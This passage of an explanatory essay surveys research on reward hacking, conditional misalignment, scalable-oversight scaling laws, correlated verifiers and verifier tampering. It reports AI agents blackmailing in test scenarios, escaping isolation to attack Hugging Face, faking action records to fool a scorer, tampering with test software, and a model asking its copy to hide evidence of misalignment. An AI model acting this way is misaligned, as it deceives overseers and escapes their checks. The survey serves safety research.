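The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined misalignment score, where higher is worse. With inoculation prompts, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

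Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents, so its stated opinions poorly predicted how later training would change it.

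The evidence on inoculation prompting is mixed. Golechha and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate the original result and found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny ran only four or five training runs per condition, and their tests gave the models strong hints. Still, these experiments suggest that a faulty reward for programming can damage a model's honesty on subjects where no reward favours lying.

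### Remedies that hide the problem

A model can also pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a mix of harmless conversations and programs with undisclosed security flaws. Training on such programs can make a model misbehave on many other subjects, and the harmless conversations were meant to prevent this. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, with and without an instruction to format the answer like code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

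| Model | No formatting instruction, up to 90% flawed programs | Code format, 20% flawed programs | Code format, 90% flawed programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested these models only with ordinary questions would have thought the remedy had worked. Two other remedies had the same weakness. Models trained on flawed programs and then on 10,000 harmless conversations still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code. After inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misbehaviour, even when they had the opposite meaning. Training a model on its own outputs, or including its reasoning, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

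These experiments show that ordinary training can unintentionally produce a policy whose good conduct depends on small details of the prompt. The trigger was a resemblance to the training data, so the experiments don't show that models behave well only when someone is checking.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this dependence on context. It labels training examples with the kind of evaluation they received, in the hope that the model will learn how its behaviour should change under stronger oversight. So far, only two deliberately small experiments support the idea.

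### When honesty spreads

Honesty can also carry over to new tasks. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half, the model answered a school-level question wrongly and admitted the mistake when asked. In the other half, it answered correctly and said so.

The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a second goal, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline or sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep that goal secret. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, although nothing in its training had mentioned secret goals. It falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases where it had none. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

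This is good evidence that narrow training in honesty can make a model more honest in other situations, but the model was trained to imitate example answers, whereas OpenAI's confession training uses a reward. The secret goals also came from instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would admit to a goal it had picked up in training. And although the model became more honest about its conduct, it still pursued the secret goals as successfully as before.

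### Aims that the reward doesn't cover

A system can follow every rule of a task and still serve another aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater that makes acceptable claims and wins with a correct verdict. Often, several sets of claims would win this way, and the debater can choose the one that best influences what the judge believes about something else. Suppose a model correctly argues that a drug works but cites only the sound studies that also make its manufacturer look good. It earns the same reward as a model that chooses among sound studies impartially, so the debate doesn't reward impartiality. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for a persistent slant over many rounds, which limits this freedom without removing it. Their analysis is mathematical and doesn't show how often trained debaters would use that freedom.

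In July 2026, OpenAI's agents seemed so preoccupied with their score that they attacked another company to learn how it was calculated. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

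Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, believes they could have earned a perfect score by submitting these flags. But the agents wrongly thought that a scorer would also read the record of their actions to see whether they had used the intended weakness, so they looked for ways to fake that record. About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained small, successful tests of such a method. The agents hoped that breaking into Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and understanding it was the main motive for about 60. Other AI agents made these classifications, and METR had little time to check them.

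These agents broke the rules even though they believed they would be checked, and they put much of their effort into getting past the check. They showed no interest in altering their chain of thought, although a scorer with access to the full record could have read that too. METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about it because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, but it also mentions other explanations.

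A desire for a high score can't explain everything the agents did, because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR also didn't investigate how this behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from its findings which rewards, if any, taught the agents to care so much about the scorer.

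## What happens as the gap between the system and its verifier widens?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past a scorer. Whether such attempts succeed depends partly on how much more capable the system is than its verifier and whether the verifier can improve as fast as the system.

### Rating both sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with this gap. They had language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, the Houdini. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

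$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in 11.

Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and two ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Engels and colleagues expect a game rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise steadily as its general ability grows, and level off once it can't play any better. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are. The researchers found all three stages in a simple counting game, then turned to four games that resemble oversight.

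The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate of oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. In these estimates, the Guard works through intermediate models whenever this improves its chances.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Helps Guards more than Houdinis | 13.5% |
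| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps Guards only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Helps Houdinis more than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI's escape in a role-played story | Helps Guards, with little effect on Houdinis | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in debate does barely better than guessing. Debate looks far safer than the other games because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others.

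In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of less capable Houdinis. This advantage should therefore stop growing once nearly every backdoor works, unless Houdinis also get better at hiding them.

The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the 400-point figures are extrapolated from the fitted lines. A post also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* reports that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, though in debate guessing keeps it near 50%. The Houdinis were also only instructed to deceive, and a model trained to win such a game could become much better at it than its general rating suggests.

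No direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, but related studies suggest that the size of the gap isn't the only thing that matters. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model to detect another's mistakes. More capable verifiers did better on open-ended factual questions. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, capability made no measurable difference, and models of the same size from different families did best. These were honest mistakes, so the results may not hold for deception.

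A fixed check can also get worse as systems improve. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that, on three sets of programming problems, wrong answers from more capable models were more likely to pass. For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar traces the effect to the pass mark. Such a verifier may still rank correct answers above wrong ones, and if it does, developers can raise the mark instead of replacing the verifier.

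### Does the verifier have to keep improving?

The Qwen team makes a stronger claim in *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026. It argues that writing a complex program has become easier than reliably checking it, that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that verifiers must therefore improve alongside the models they train. It judges a verifier by three qualities:

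- *Scalability*: it is cheap enough to use throughout training.
- *Faithfulness*: it measures what the user wants, not a narrow substitute.
- *Robustness*: it stays accurate on unusual outputs and on outputs from a model trained to pass it.

Most verifiers have only two of the three properties they need, which are being easy to run at scale, being hard to exploit, and covering most of what users want. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Covering more usually takes judgement. A model can judge answers at scale, but a system in training can learn to exploit that model. Human experts are harder to exploit, but they can't review millions of answers.

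The team's work on websites shows how a better verifier can help. When a model judged pages from their code and screenshots, the system being trained wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. The team then built a judge that clicks and takes other actions on the page in a browser and scores what happens. The new judge stopped the padding and led to better websites.

For whole software projects, the verifier was an AI agent asked to pick the best of up to four versions. Its choice had the best test score 57.9% of the time with the first set of instructions and 67.4% with the fourth. With a fifth set, which had more detailed rules, the rate fell to 59.6%. In a separate comparison of four underlying models, all using the fourth set of instructions, the rate ranged from 54.5% to 70.4%.

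These experiments support the case for improving verifiers, but they don't show that every fixed reward must fail. The team cites the theorem by Skalse and colleagues to argue that reward hacking is inevitable, but the theorem doesn't predict what training will produce. The experiments also don't compare the effort needed to write a program with the effort needed to check it.

Measuring whether a verifier has improved is also difficult. The team scored its agent against each project's original tests, although it had introduced the agent because tests miss much of what users want. *Pramana* (2026) describes the general problem as a regress in which measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers, and getting better answers may require a stronger judge, whose accuracy must also be measured.

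Exact proof checking is the clearest exception to the team's claim, because a sound proof checker rejects false proofs from any prover. In Engels and colleagues' terms, a dishonest prover's rating stays flat as it becomes more capable. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested something similar with Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using records of agents that had behaved deceptively. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger. A method that added formal verification stayed above 90% accuracy, even when a 7-billion-parameter judge assessed a 72-billion-parameter agent.

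The specification can then become the weak point, as in the misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition. The developer can also require the output to contain the same items as the input, but the program could still take a century to run or send a copy of the list to a stranger. A more capable system can find more unwanted programs that meet the same specification.

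This supports part of the Qwen team's argument, since people often notice what they left out of a specification only after they see a bad result. Still, a flaw in a specification is easier to deal with than a flaw in a judge. Once the developer adds the missing condition, every later program has to meet it, and training can't weaken it. Some specifications are also complete from the start, such as a request for two primes with a given product.

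### Letting each model check the next

Better verifiers need more judgement than people can supply. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI output grows with computing power while oversight depends on people's time, so the share of work that people can check shrinks towards zero. People's skill at checking also declines as AI takes over the junior jobs where they learned it.

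One proposal is to let AI systems take over the checking in stages. People first establish that one model is trustworthy. That model then oversees a somewhat more capable one, which oversees the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*.

The first step requires a model that is weak enough for people to check and capable enough to check its successor. Its verdicts must also be honest when nobody checks them, since people would hardly need the model if they could check every verdict themselves. Honest answers during testing don't establish that its unchecked verdicts will be honest. If the first model approves a dishonest successor, that successor becomes the next verifier.

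Engels and colleagues work out how many steps such a chain should have. In a simple case, each point of general rating adds one point to both game ratings, and a Guard has an advantage of $a$ points over a Houdini of equal general ability. If the chain covers a total gap of $D$ points in $n$ equal steps, the probability that every step succeeds is

$$\left(1+10^{(D/n-a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

More steps make each gap smaller but add opportunities to fail. With $D = 800$ and $a = 400$, oversight succeeds 9% of the time in one step, 25% in two, 33% in four and 23% in ten, so even the best chain fails about two-thirds of the time. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, because even a tiny step would succeed at most half the time.

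High reliability at each step can still leave a long chain unreliable. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

of the time. To reach 95% overall, each step would have to work about 99.5% of the time. Failures may not be independent, however. If they all had one cause, so that either every step worked or none did, the chain would work 95% of the time.

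### Shared blind spots

Developers could make each step more reliable by using several verifiers, but the gain shrinks when the verifiers share causes of failure. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how many accepted answers are wrong when each answer has to pass every check in a series. In one example, half of the answers are wrong at first, and each check catches 70% of wrong answers on average. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, 4.7% would be wrong. After ten checks, the figures would be 0.0006% with independent checks and 1.8% with correlated ones.

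Later checks achieve less because the wrong answers that reach them are mostly the ones that are hard to detect. If some wrong answers pass every check, reliability has a limit. Suppose half of all answers are wrong and 10% of the wrong ones pass every check. Even if the checks never reject a correct answer, about 9% of accepted answers will be wrong, however many checks developers add.

A majority vote can even do worse than a single judge. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and each judge accepts a correct one 90% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 40% are plausible enough to convince a judge 60% of the time, and the rest never convince anyone. Of the answers that one judge accepts, 79% are correct. A majority of a very large panel accepts every correct answer but also every plausible wrong one, so only 71% of the answers it accepts are correct. Iyengar proves that, given enough attempts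 at each question, extra votes make the result worse when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Real model judges met this condition on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Models often share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. This is a problem for a chain in which each model checks its developer's next, more accurate model.

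However, verifiers from different developers can catch many of one another's mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether agents had met specific requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A system trained against all three could still earn a reward for wrong work where their errors overlap.

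Han recommends making verifiers less alike instead of adding more of the same kind. Developers could use models from other families or checks that rely on different evidence. A check that runs the code, for example, doesn't depend on how convincing the system's explanation is.

### When the system can reach its verifier

The calculations so far treat a verifier as a rule that turns an answer into a verdict. It is also software running on a physical machine, and the reward is whatever number that machine records. Suppose a false answer passes the check with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the system manages to alter the check or its records with probability $t$. A false answer then earns a reward with probability at most

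$$\varepsilon + t.$$

In the earlier example of checking a sum, $\varepsilon$ was about 3 in 10 billion. If $t$ is one in a million, nearly all the risk comes from tampering, and a stronger proof method would make almost no difference. A more capable system can't raise $\varepsilon$ above its bound in such a proof, but it may well raise $t$.

Tampering with the verifier is already a problem in training. The Qwen team found that about 8% of the coding attempts it reviewed from its model involved tampering with the software that runs the tests, although these attempts passed less often than average. Developers can run the verifier on a separate machine and keep its records where the system can't change them, but the verifier still has to receive the system's output. A program that the verifier has to run, or a long text that a model has to read, gives the system more ways to interfere than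 a proof in a fixed format. A proof checker can also be small enough for people to inspect closely.

Evaluations that measure a system's ability have the same weakness. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts cheating attempts.

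| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Any cheating that METR missed also counts as success in all three figures, so even the lowest could overstate what the model can do honestly.

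If the next model appears to cheat less, it may be more honest or better at avoiding detection. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says ordinary pre-release testing can't rule out that a model has learned to evade detection, because ruling it out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

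The same uncertainty affects any plan based on the capability gap. A developer has to know how capable the next model is before choosing the number of steps in a chain of overseers, but estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on how detected cheating is treated.
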